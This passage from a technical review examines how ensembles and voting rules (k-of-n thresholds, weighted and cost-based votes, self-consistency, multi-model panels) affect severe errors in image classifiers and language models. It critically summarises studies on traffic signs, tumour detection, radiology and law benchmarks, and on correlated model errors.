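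Ensembles raised overall performance in all 15 comparisons, but often by more for some groups than for others. When the task was to predict whether a person was at least 40, accuracy on the main collection rose by 2.2 points, but the gap between men and women in the true-positive rate (the share of positive cases that the model identifies) widened by 1.7 points. In other comparisons the gap stayed the same or narrowed. Schweighofer and colleagues found evidence that the members' predictions differed from one another more for some groups than for others, so averaging can correct more errors in those groups.

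An ensemble can widen the gap between groups while helping both. If it raises the true-positive rate from 90% to 94% in one group and from 80% to 82% in another, the gap grows from 10 points to 12. *FAIR-Ensemble* mainly examines accuracy within each group, while Schweighofer and colleagues mainly examine differences between groups, so both can be right. For severe failures, the number of errors in the worse-served group matters more than the gap.

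The X-ray results provide little evidence about such failures. The networks predicted "no finding", so the true-positive rate is the share of healthy patients the model correctly clears, while the severe failure would be to clear a patient who is ill. The gap in the true-positive rate between age groups grew by 0.8 points. A second measure, which averages the gaps for healthy and ill patients, grew by only 0.3 points, which implies that the gap in missed illness hardly changed.

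Age, gender and race also divide a collection into large groups, but a rare disease may have only a few dozen test images, too few to show whether an ensemble helps. As with the dangerous inputs in the previous section, whether it helps depends on whether each member usually gets the class right, and adding members trained from different random seeds is unlikely to change that.

### The cost of more members

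Running M models on K views each takes K × M runs. In the X-ray system of Butoi and colleagues, the extra views added more than a second per image with five networks. A car at 50 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time. Timings would differ on a vehicle's computer, but the extra views would still multiply the number of runs by sixteen.

Running all members at the same time reduces the delay to that of the slowest member plus the vote, but the car then needs enough processors, memory and power for all of them. To save energy, Chan and colleagues suggest running extra models only when two disagree. With a hard vote among three, this gives the same answers as running all three, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. If the first two disagree on 5% of inputs, the system runs an average of 2.05 models per input instead of 3. However, it takes longest on the inputs where the models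 disagree, when a driver may have the least time, so engineers still have to plan for the full delay.

A developer could also use the computation for one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network that performed equally well on CIFAR-10. The two also performed equally well on a newer set of test images, on which networks usually make more errors. Both did better than a single ResNet-18, largely on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

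Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles hold up unusually well when the test images differ from the training data. For single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The same relationship held for ensembles, including those of mixed architectures, so an ensemble and a single network that are equally accurate on familiar images are about equally accurate on unfamiliar ones. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that an ensemble fixes a single network's weakness on new kinds of data.

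They matched the ensemble and the wider network on performance, not on computation, so the comparison does not show which needs less computation. Abe and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single large network performs about as well as an ensemble with a similar number of parameters, while Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which a diverse ensemble reaches the same accuracy with less computation. A single network also has no other members, so disagreement between members cannot trigger a handover of control. None of the comparisons counted severe errors. A developer who has 50 milliseconds per picture would need to fit both designs into that limit and count the severe errors of each.

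## Choosing the voting rule when errors have unequal costs

A developer can change an ensemble's severe-error rate without changing its members by changing the rule that combines their predictions. In tumour detection, a majority vote treats a missed tumour and a false alarm alike. Other rules reduce one error but increase the other, and the best rule depends on how harmful each error is and how often tumours occur.

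### One, two or three alarms

A k-of-n rule raises an alarm when at least k of n members do. If each member raises one with probability p, independently of the others, the rule raises one with probability

Σⱼ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n.

Suppose three tumour detectors make independent errors, and each misses 10% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy scans. The last two columns of the table give the total cost for 10,000 scans, 1% of which show a tumour. The unit is the cost of one false alarm.

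| Alarm if | Tumours missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss = 100 | Cost if a miss = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single detector raises one | 10% | 5% | 1,495 | 10,495 |
| At least one of three does | 0.1% | 14.3% | 1,422 | 1,512 |
| At least two of three do | 2.8% | 0.7% | 352 | 2,872 |
| All three do | 27.1% | 0.01% | 2,711 | 27,101 |

The any-alarm rule is best if a miss is more than about 496 times as bad as a false alarm. The majority rule is best if a miss is between about three and 496 times as bad, and requiring all three alarms is best only if it is less than about three times as bad.

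The choice of voting rule depends as much on the share of scans that show a tumour as on the costs of the errors. In a specialist clinic where 10% of scans show one, the any-alarm rule is better than the majority rule when a miss is more than about 45 times as bad as a false alarm. At 1%, the any-alarm rule raises 14 false alarms for every tumour it finds. If doctors stop taking the alarms seriously, they will miss some of the tumours the rule detects, and the table does not count those misses.

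Li and Hai prove, for their one-factor model, that correlated errors make the any-alarm rule miss more and the unanimous rule raise more false alarms. With a latent correlation of 0.6 among the three detectors, the any-alarm rule misses about 2.2% of tumours, 22 times as many as under independence, and has a false-alarm rate of 11.1%. The majority rule misses 7.3% and has a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. These two rules are equally good when a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false alarm, down from 496 times under independence. A hospital that considers a miss 300 times as bad would therefore choose the majority rule if it assumed independence, although the any-alarm rule would be better.

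### Weighted hard votes

When some members are better than others, a weighted hard vote gives each a weight wᵢ and picks the class with the highest score:

score(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ × vᵢ(c),

where vᵢ(c) is 1 if member i chose class c and 0 otherwise. For two classes and independent members, the weights that minimise the number of errors are

wᵢ = log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ),

where pᵢ is the member's accuracy. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a short derivation. Independence means that the probabilities of the individual votes can be multiplied. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote adds its member's log-odds to one side.

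If three members are 99%, 90% and 90% accurate, their weights are 4.60, 2.20 and 2.20. The best member outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote always gives its answer. This is better than a plain majority, which would err on 1.18% of cases, while the best member alone errs on 1%. If the best member is only 95% accurate, its weight is 2.94 and the other two can outvote it. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compares these weights with a plain majority using a bound on the error rate. It shows that when members are independent and only slightly better than chance, the advantage of the weights grows with the variance of the members' accuracies. There is no advantage if all members are equally accurate. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) concludes that a plain majority is the best rule in that case, and applies this result to repeated samples from one language model.

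Weights are hard to set for very reliable members. Increasing a member's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises its weight from 4.6 to 6.9, and a member that made no errors in testing would get an infinite weight. The formula also counts every error equally.

To bring in costs, the developer has to treat alarms and silences separately and move the threshold. Li and Hai give the classical rule for equally good, independent members. Let s be the share of tumours that a member detects and f its false-alarm rate on healthy scans. Then k alarms out of n justify raising an alarm if

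k × log(s/f) + (n − k) × log((1 − s)/(1 − f)) ≥ log κ.

The number κ is the share of healthy scans times the cost of a false alarm, divided by the share of scans with a tumour times the cost of a miss. In the example, each alarm adds 2.89 and each silence subtracts 2.25, so one alarm out of three gives −1.61. If a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, κ is 0.99 and log κ is −0.01. One alarm is not enough, because −1.61 is below log κ. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly, log κ is −2.31 and one alarm is enough, even though the probability of a tumour given that vote is only 0.2%.

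### How far one member can sway the result

In a weighted hard vote, one member can overrule all the others if its weight exceeds half of the total. Under the any-alarm rule, any member can raise the alarm alone, and under the unanimous rule any member can block it.

In a soft vote, a member's influence depends on its confidence. The weighted version picks the class with the highest Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(c), where pᵢ(c) is member i's probability for class c and the weights wᵢ add up to one. With two classes and three equally weighted members, a member that gives one class 100% wins if the other two give that class more than 25% on average. With five equally weighted members, the other four must average more than 37.5%. Averaging logits instead of probabilities removes this limit on a single member's influence. A member at 99.99% then outweighs two members at 2%, although the three probabilities average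 only 35%.

A median takes the middle value and ignores how extreme the others are. If three networks output steering angles of 2, 3 and 40 degrees, the average is 15 and the median is 3. The median of three probabilities exceeds a threshold exactly when at least two of them do, so it works like a 2-of-3 rule whose threshold the developer can still adjust. For the three views of the skin lesion in the background section, the median melanoma probability is 0.45, which gives the same answer as the hard vote. Medians work poorly with many classes. If each of three members assigns all its probability to a different class, the median for every class is zero.

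### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

A soft vote produces probabilities, so the rule of picking the answer with the lowest expected cost works for an ensemble as it does for a single model. If p̄(y) is the members' average probability for class y, the program chooses the answer a that minimises

Σ_y C(a, y) × p̄(y),

where C(a, y) is the cost of answering a when the truth is y. With two classes this amounts to a lower threshold for the more harmful error. If a missed tumour costs 100 and a false alarm 1, the program should raise an alarm whenever p̄ for a tumour exceeds 1/101, or about 1%.

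When the threshold is as low as 1%, a single member can raise the alarm. If two of three members give a tumour a probability of zero, the third needs to give it only about 3%, so averaging behaves much like the any-alarm rule. Averaging is also very sensitive to errors in small probabilities. A network that regularly outputs 3% when the true frequency is 0.1% will constantly set off alarms, while one that rounds small probabilities down to zero will rarely do so.

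With more than two classes, the answer with the lowest expected loss may not be the most probable one. Suppose an ensemble assigns a speed-limit sign probabilities of 0.40 for 120 km/h, 0.35 for 30 and 0.25 for 20. Answering 120 when the limit is 20 or 30 has a loss of 10, answering 20 or 30 when it is 120 has a loss of 2, and confusing 20 with 30 has a loss of 1. The expected losses are 6 for answering 120, 1.05 for 30 and 1.15 for 20, so the car should assume the limit is 30.

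Karthik and colleagues tested the rule on large image collections, with costs taken from a class tree. It lowered the average severity of the top answer only slightly, because networks often gave one class so much probability that the tree costs could not change the choice. But the classes it ranked second to twentieth were far closer to the true class than those in an ordinary ranking. This helps a person choosing from the list, but not a machine that acts on the first entry.

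Karthik and colleagues also compared the quality of the probabilities that the rule would need. On the ImageNet-based collection, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.6% for an ordinary network. For a network trained to spread its probability over related classes, the gap was 57%, or 11% after a correction. Training a network to make milder mistakes can therefore make its probabilities less reliable for cost-based decisions.

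A less specific answer sometimes has the lowest expected cost. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025), in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, allow answers from any level of a class tree. They give the example of two cancers that need different treatments. If the model cannot tell them apart, it may be best to report just "cancer" and start a treatment that works for both. When the cost of an error is its distance in the tree, the best answer is the most specific category with a probability above 50%. As they blurred a picture of a golden retriever, the most likely single class became wrong, but one of their cost-based rules changed its answer to "hunting dog", which was still correct.

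On ordinary pictures, Plaud and colleagues report modest relative improvements of 1% to 5% on most measures and 10% on mistake severity. These figures are relative to the average of the other decision rules they tried, so the gain over the best of those rules would be smaller. The rules mostly agree when a network is nearly certain and diverge as the pictures get blurrier. This is encouraging for preventing severe errors on hard inputs, provided that the network becomes less certain on them.

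Cost reductions can be larger when errors have very unequal costs. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) used a cost table in which mistaking an animal for a vehicle could cost more or less than the reverse. Applying costs to the predicted probabilities cut the cost of mistakes by at least 55% on handwritten digits and 38% on CIFAR-10, compared with building the costs into training. The paper's networks were also trained differently, to estimate the amount of evidence for each class, so the decision rule may not account for the whole reduction.

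### Risk-based weights for road signs

Gao and colleagues compared these kinds of vote on severe errors. They split the 12,630 test images of German traffic signs in half and used one half to calculate a risk score for each of their three networks. They then weighted each network in inverse proportion to its risk score, giving AlexNet 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573. They also gave GPT-4o, a language model, the severity ratings and each network's errors and asked it for weights. Its weights were more even, at 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419.

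They counted errors on the other half, so the weights came from separate data. But both halves belong to the same collection, so the test does not show whether the weights would work for another country's signs or with another camera. The table gives the errors at level 2 (a serious accident is possible) and level 1 (minor effects). The second pair of columns comes from a new random split of the same images.

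| | Level 2, first split | Level 1, first split | Level 2, second split | Level 1, second split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 45 | 155 | 33 | 154 |
| VGG16 | 20 | 62 | 20 | 72 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 17 | 27 | 16 | 25 |
| Majority | 17 | 56 | 16 | 60 |
| Weighted hard vote | 16 | 27 | 16 | 25 |
| Soft vote | 14 | 47 | 15 | 52 |
| Weighted soft vote | 11 | 24 | 14 | 28 |
| Soft vote, GPT-4o's weights | 13 | 42 | 14 | 45 |

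Majority voting made as many severe errors as EfficientNetB0 alone and about twice as many minor ones. The weighted soft vote made 11 severe errors instead of 17 on the first split and 14 instead of 16 on the second, where the soft vote with GPT-4o's weights also made 14. Differences of six and two images out of 6,315 are too small to be sure of, and the two splits share many images, so the second is only a partial check on the first. On the first split, soft voting with GPT-4o's weights was slightly more accurate, at 98.50% against 98.40%, but made two more severe errors.

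In the weighted hard vote, EfficientNetB0 has more than half of the weight, so the result is always its answer. The reported results for the vote and for EfficientNetB0 alone are identical on the second split but differ by one severe error on the first, which must be a mistake. An earlier workshop paper by Gao, Wen and Machida, *Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System*, had warned that weights can give some voters disproportionate influence. In the weighted soft vote, the other two networks can change the result only when EfficientNetB0 gives no class a probability above about 87%.

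Gao and colleagues then altered the test images with two standard attacks that mislead the networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by one small step in the direction that most increases a network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten smaller steps and causes far more errors. The table shows level 2 errors on the second split for two strengths of each attack.

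| | Unaltered | FGSM, 0.03 | FGSM, 0.05 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 33 | 52 | 69 | 539 | 614 |
| Majority | 16 | 15 | 14 | 338 | 324 |
| Weighted hard vote | 16 | 22 | 21 | 62 | 64 |
| Soft vote | 15 | 13 | 13 | 66 | 70 |
| Weighted soft vote | 14 | 15 | 13 | 48 | 48 |

Gao and colleagues compare the ensembles with AlexNet, the weakest network, which makes the improvement look very large. Comparing them with the best single network is harder. EfficientNetB0 made 118 severe errors under the weaker PGD attack when tested by itself, but the weighted hard vote, which should repeat EfficientNetB0's answers, made only 62. The two tests probably used different altered images. If so, EfficientNetB0 made 62 severe errors on the images that the ensemble received, and the weighted soft vote reduced that number by about a quarter, to 48. The soft vote still misclassified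 38% of the images, though most of those errors were rated harmless or minor.

The majority vote made 338 severe errors, even though its accuracy, 61.7%, was almost the same as the soft vote's 61.9%. This is likely because the system used AlexNet's answer when all three networks disagreed, and AlexNet made by far the most severe errors under attack. Using EfficientNetB0's answer instead, or warning the driver that there was no majority, might have avoided many of the 338.

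VGG16, EfficientNetB0 and all the ensembles made no severe errors on unaltered images from ArTS, a second collection of road signs. Under the weaker PGD attack, VGG16 on its own made 26 severe errors, the majority vote made 43 and the weighted soft vote made 15.

In this system, the severity ratings affect only the weights. The final step still picks the class with the highest combined probability, even if that class is 70 km/h and the runner-up is 20 km/h. Choosing the class with the lowest expected cost would apply the ratings to the final step too, but Gao and colleagues did not test this rule.

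### Thresholds for panels of language models

Li and Hai tested cost-based k-of-n rules on a much larger scale, with 28 language models that had to approve or reject each item. The items were claims to check against evidence, worked solutions to maths problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Half of the maths solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and 44% of the programs contained a planted fault. Every model judged all 1,557 items four times, once in its most predictable setting and three times with random sampling, which gave 174,384 votes.

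Li and Hai defined a panel's loss as the share of good items it rejected plus κ times the share of bad items it approved, and used five values of κ from 0.25 to 4. They estimated each model's error rates and the correlations between models on the odd-numbered items, and used these estimates to predict the best threshold for each panel and each κ. They then measured the loss on the even-numbered items. The table shows the average loss, multiplied by 100.

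| Rule | Loss |
|---|---|
| Majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold with measured correlations | 50.77 |

Taking costs into account lowered the loss by 7.75, and modelling the correlations lowered it by a further 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33). The two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so many of those choices must have made little difference to the loss. Even the lowest loss is high, given that approving everything when κ is below 1 and rejecting everything otherwise would give a loss of 75 without reading any items.

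The benefit depended on having different models. Loss was 20% lower than under majority voting for panels that included different models, but only 2% lower for panels of three samples from one model. Openly available models from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. For repeated samples of one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Choosing models from different families did not clearly help, since pairs from the same family were no more correlated once Li and Hai adjusted for differences in ability.

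Unanimous approval can also be weak evidence when members' errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, because the members may all have made the same mistake. Li and Hai give a nine-member example in which nine approvals are weaker evidence of a good item than eight. No k-of-n rule can account for this, because a rule that accepts an item with eight approvals must also accept one with nine.

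The experiment covers only moderate differences in cost. In the tumour example, a miss as bad as 100 false alarms gives a κ of 0.99, which is within the tested range, but a miss as bad as 1,000 gives 0.099, which is outside it. At such extremes the best threshold depends on how often nearly all members fail together, and a few hundred items measure this part of the distribution worst. The correlation estimates were also rough, and 77% of the fitted correlation matrices needed adjusting to be mathematically possible. Li and Hai compared the thresholds with majority voting but not with the strongest model on each panel, so the results do not show that a panel is better than its best member.

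The near-perfect correlation between samples of one model comes from one-word verdicts, which leave little room for variation. When Li and Hai let five models reason step by step about 200 of the claims, the latent correlation between samples of the same model on false claims fell from 1.00 to 0.80 (interval 0.60 to 0.98). The correlation between different models that reasoned about the same kind of claim was only 0.38.

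## Voting with language models

A language-model ensemble can combine repeated samples from one model, one model's answers to several versions of a question, or answers from different models.

### What varies between the answers

Suppose a doctor asks a model how much of a drug a 70 kg patient should get per day. The dose is 15 mg per kilogram per day, split into three portions, so the right answer is 1,050 mg.

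In self-consistency, the repeated sampling method that Wang and colleagues introduced, only the chain of reasoning varies between answers. If the model sometimes multiplies incorrectly, one sample may end with 1,005 mg and another with 1,500 mg, but most will end with 1,050 mg. If the model interprets the prompt as 15 mg per kilogram three times a day, most samples will end with 3,150 mg, and the vote will select a threefold overdose.

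Varying the prompt is the closest counterpart to test-time augmentation of images, where each version of the question serves as a view. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, had a model paraphrase each question several times and answer every paraphrase, then put the answers to a vote. A paraphrase that asks for the total daily dose might prevent the misreading. Developers can also reorder parts of a prompt, such as the options of a multiple-choice question. A model that tends to pick the first option when unsure will pick different answers in different orders, so its guesses no longer form a majority.

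A panel puts the same question to different models, which may have learned different facts. Suppose the doctor's question leaves out the dose per kilogram and the model learned an outdated one. Sampling that model again or rewording the question is unlikely to help, but a model trained on other texts may give the current dose. The panel will still fail if the outdated dose is common in the training texts of all its models.

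### Scattered and shared wrong answers

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as no other answer gets more. The outcome therefore depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. For example, a model might get each of two questions right 40% of the time. Its wrong answers to the first are all different, as they might be after random slips in arithmetic, while its wrong answers to the second are all the same. The table shows how often the vote is right if the program breaks ties at random.

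| Samples | Wrong answers all different | One shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 71% | 32% |
| 11 | 97% | 25% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% |

Voting can therefore produce the right answer to a question that the model usually gets wrong, provided that its wrong answers vary enough. The format of the question limits how much they can vary. An arithmetic problem has countless wrong answers, a multiple-choice question usually has three or four, and a yes-or-no question has one. The overdose in the example belongs in the last column because it comes from a plausible misreading that leads to the same number each time.

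### Matching free-text answers

Before a program can count votes, it has to identify which answers mean the same thing. This is easy for the letters of a multiple-choice question and much harder for free text. Suppose a model is asked seven times for the cause of a patient's chest pain and answers "pulmonary embolism" twice, "a blood clot in the lung" twice and "pneumonia" three times. A program that compares the exact words picks pneumonia, which has three votes to two for each of the other phrases. If it counts those two phrases as the same answer, pulmonary embolism wins by four votes to three.

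Mathematics has reliable tools for checking whether two answers match. Kozodoi and colleagues marked answers to maths problems by standardising the notation and then using an algebra program to check whether two expressions were equal, and a voting program could do the same. Programs written by coding agents are also easy to compare, since only their outputs have to be compared. For diagnoses, a developer might use a list of synonyms or a second language model. Either can introduce severe mistakes, for instance by treating "melanoma" and "no sign of melanoma", or 5 mg and 50 mg, as the same answer.

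Asking a second model to pick the best answer avoids the need to match answers but brings back the problem of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted their wrong answers as correct when they matched the key.

Long answers are even harder to vote on. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a benchmark of Colombian law and found that only about half of the legal norms the models cited in free-text answers were correct. Two legal opinions can reach the same conclusion while one relies on a statute that does not exist, and a vote on the conclusion would not reveal this. A program could vote on each claim separately, but the winning claims might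 not fit together into one argument. Kozodoi and colleagues restrict their method to tasks where it is clear whether two answers are equivalent.

### Gains from repeated samples and paraphrases

Self-consistency first showed gains on questions where the models of 2022 still made many mistakes and the final answers were short and easy to compare. Later studies have found gains, though usually smaller ones, on other kinds of questions.

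The largest of these tests, *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), has 24,860 multiple-choice questions about the law of mainland China and Hong Kong, on subjects such as public safety, domestic violence and consumer rights. The researchers drew five answers to each question from each of 20 models and compared the accuracy of the majority answer with that of a single answer. Voting improved accuracy for 18 of the models. Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.4 percentage points and reached 76.6%, while GPT-4o gained 0.8 and reached 81.2%. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers hardly varied, barely changed. Vicuna-13B, which was right on only about 30% of the questions, lost 0.6 points, presumably because its most frequent answer was often wrong.

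Cao and colleagues conclude that majority voting can make models safer, but they measured accuracy on questions about safety, not the harm that a wrong answer would do. The gains in accuracy were also uneven. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose, but its accuracy on domestic violence fell by 0.9 points. The figures call for some caution, because in a manual check of questions that language models had converted to multiple choice, only 89.8% were correct. In addition, GPT-4o reportedly gave at least three right answers out of five on 82.8% of the questions, so its majority vote should have been right at least that often, but the reported accuracy of its vote is lower.

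Kozodoi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services asked which kind of variation works best when the number of runs is limited. They tested Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, on 400 questions from each of six benchmarks, including general knowledge, mathematics and film reviews. Each method combined two, four or six answers by vote, and the researchers used separate questions to choose the number for each benchmark. The table shows each method's gain over a single answer, in percentage points.

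| What varied | Average gain in accuracy | Questions with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random sampling | 0.9 | 22.8% |
| Spelling, through added typing errors | 1.2 | 37.8% |
| Wording, through paraphrases | 1.8 | 27.4% |

Typing errors produced the most disagreement, but paraphrases produced the largest gain (95% interval 0.9 to 2.7). Kozodoi and colleagues' explanation is that a good paraphrase preserves the question's meaning, so the right answer stays the same and may be easier to find, while a typing error in an important word can lead the model to a wrong answer.

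The gains were smaller for better models. On general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, paraphrasing raised accuracy by 2.75 points for Haiku, 2 points for the larger Sonnet, and 0.25 points for Opus, the largest of the three. Repeated sampling did not improve Opus's accuracy, and typing errors lowered it by 1.25 points. Haiku with paraphrasing reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for a single answer from Sonnet, so switching to Sonnet was the better choice for a developer who could afford it.

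Some of these differences are probably due to chance. For repeated samples on the multilingual questions, the researchers voted over only two answers and broke ties at random. As with two views of an image, such a vote is on average no more accurate than a single answer, yet the reported accuracy rose from 79.75% to 81%, or by five questions out of 400. Voting is unlikely to explain that gain, and paraphrases beat repeated samples on the same benchmark by only slightly more, 1.5 points. The average over all six benchmarks is more reliable, but the limit of six answers may put repeated sampling at a disadvantage, since on the maths problems it kept improving up to ten samples and nearly caught up with paraphrasing.

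### High-risk errors in radiology

These studies all counted right and wrong answers. Wind and colleagues also counted high-risk errors, which their radiologist's labels defined. They tested 34 open-weight models from seven families. Each model answered the 200 text questions in RadSaFE-200 six times, with different material in the prompt each time.

| Material in the prompt | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
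|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Retrieved passages | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| The same explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |

The retrieved text came from Radiopaedia, an online reference work for radiologists. The report from the multi-step search led to more correct answers than the plain passages, but also more high-risk errors. A developer who compared the two by accuracy alone would have chosen the report despite its additional high-risk errors.

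#### Repeated samples

In a separate experiment, eight of the models answered each question up to 20 times, and the majority answer replaced the model's single most predictable answer. Without supporting material, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0% and high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%, or by about five out of 150 across the eight models and 200 questions. With retrieved passages, the high-risk error rate fell from 7.4% to 6.9%. With the radiologist's explanation plus a distracting sentence, it stayed at 2.8%.

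The design gave voting little room to improve the answers. The models were instructed to reply with only the letter of an option, and those without a built-in reasoning stage could write at most ten tokens (words or parts of words). Those models therefore wrote no chains of reasoning that could vary, much as in Li and Hai's test with one-word verdicts. The result is good evidence about repeated one-letter answers but weaker evidence about self-consistency as Wang and colleagues designed it.

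#### Panels of three

Wind and colleagues also formed four panels of three models before the analysis and took a majority vote in each. One panel combined three mid-sized models from different companies, one combined three large models, one used three sizes of Qwen, and the last mixed both sizes and companies. The table gives high-risk error rates for questions answered without supporting material. Its last column gives the share of questions on which all three members chose the same wrong option, whether or not it was high-risk.

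| Panel | Average member | Safest member | Vote | Synchronized failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized | 6.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Large | 7.3% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Three sizes of Qwen | 10.2% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Mixed | 9.8% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

All four votes had a lower rate than the 12.0% average of the 34 models, but most of that advantage comes from the choice of members. The panel members averaged 8.5% on their own, and voting lowered this to 7.4%. In the panel of large models, the vote did slightly worse than the average member. DeepSeek-R1 was the safest and most accurate of that panel's three models, but the other two could outvote it.

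Across the 12 combinations of panel and prompt material tested, voting had an average high-risk error rate of 5.2%, compared with 4.4% for each panel's safest member. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because the safest member was chosen in hindsight from results on the same 200 questions. The most accurate member of each panel averaged 4.8%. A single question changes a panel's rate by 0.5 percentage points, so these gaps are too small to show which approach is safer, but voting had no clear advantage over choosing one good model.

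Synchronized failures averaged 5.9% without supporting material. The three mid-sized models would have agreed on a wrong answer for about 0.04% of questions if they had erred independently and picked at random among three wrong options. The measured rate was 4.5%, about a hundred times as high.

The tie-breaking rule may have added some errors. When the three members chose three different options, the program took the alphabetically first one, which is usually A. On at least nine of the 15 worst questions, A was also the most common wrong answer. The people who wrote the questions may have put the most tempting wrong option first, or the models may tend to choose A when unsure. The data can't show which explanation is right because all models saw the options in the same order. Researchers could find out by shuffling the options for each member.

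#### Shared evidence

Retrieval lowered the panels' total error rate from 17.0% to 14.5% but raised the rate of synchronized failures, or unanimous mistakes, from 5.9% to 6.5%. These failures therefore grew from about a third of the panels' errors to nearly half. A likely reason is that the researchers gave every model the same retrieved text for each question, so a text that pointed to the wrong diagnosis could mislead the whole panel.

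This effect can be strong on individual questions. On one question about the blood vessels of the chest, 82% of the 34 models gave a high-risk answer without supporting material, 18% did with retrieved passages, and all 34 did with the report from the multi-step search. No panel of these models could have corrected that answer by voting once every member had read the report. On a question about a child's chest tumour, the rate rose from 44% without material to 85% with the passages and 97% with the report. Retrieving a separate text for each member might make their errors less correlated, but the experiment did not test this.

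The radiologist's explanations lowered high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6% on average, far more than voting did, and lowered them in all 34 models. But the radiologist wrote them knowing the right answers, and some come close to stating them. For example, one question asks which statement about treating narrowed leg arteries matches current guidelines. The right option recommends two anti-clotting drugs after a stent, and the explanation says that guidelines recommend this treatment. The 2.6% is therefore the best result that good evidence can achieve, and the error rate with real retrieval was much higher. The drop still suggests that most of the high-risk errors came from missing knowledge, which more votes among the same models would not supply. On two questions, about 65% of the models chose a high-risk answer even with the explanation.

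### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues tested a much larger panel of 15 models, without web access, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions (48 errors), while the average member was right on 74.5%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5% (29 errors), and three other models also beat the vote.

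The researchers blame shared errors. If 15 models with this average accuracy had erred independently, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may exaggerate the overlap, because it may include questions that only one model missed, which would count as perfect agreement.

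At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they conclude from this that the models collectively know the answers although no vote can extract them. The figure does not support that conclusion, because every question had four options and 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of the questions.

Some of the shared failures come from flaws in the questions. Two of the ten hardest ask about an administrative resolution whose text was missing from the prompt, and another has an answer option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". All the models may fail such questions without sharing any misconception about the law.

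The test also gave all 15 models equal votes, including two that were right less than 60% of the time. A panel of the four strongest, or a vote weighted by accuracy, might have done better than Gemini alone. Manrique and colleagues did not report either, so their advice to rely on better models and authoritative sources instead of consensus goes somewhat beyond the evidence. They also did not rate how harmful the wrong options were, so it is unknown how many of the vote's 19 extra errors were severe.

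### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and their co-authors studied shared errors on a far larger scale, using published answers from two leaderboards that rank language models. Stanford University's leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the one from the company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. This keeps shared errors separate from the agreement between accurate models that comes from both being right.

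On the Stanford data, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face data, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated models would agree more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the agreement affects a vote in the same way whatever its cause.

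More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. According to the researchers' regression on the Stanford data, two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy give the same answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added about 7 points, sharing a base architecture about 8, and higher accuracy about 5.

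Faulty answer keys could explain part of this pattern. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the correct one, and their agreement will count as a shared error. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so faulty answers in the key account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a hiring market, which works like a 1-of-n rule because an applicant needs only one firm to offer an interview. Each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of these rejections are correct, since good models should agree that a weak applicant is unsuitable. But the result shows that even 20 chances can give little protection when the decisions are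 correlated.

### Choosing a panel

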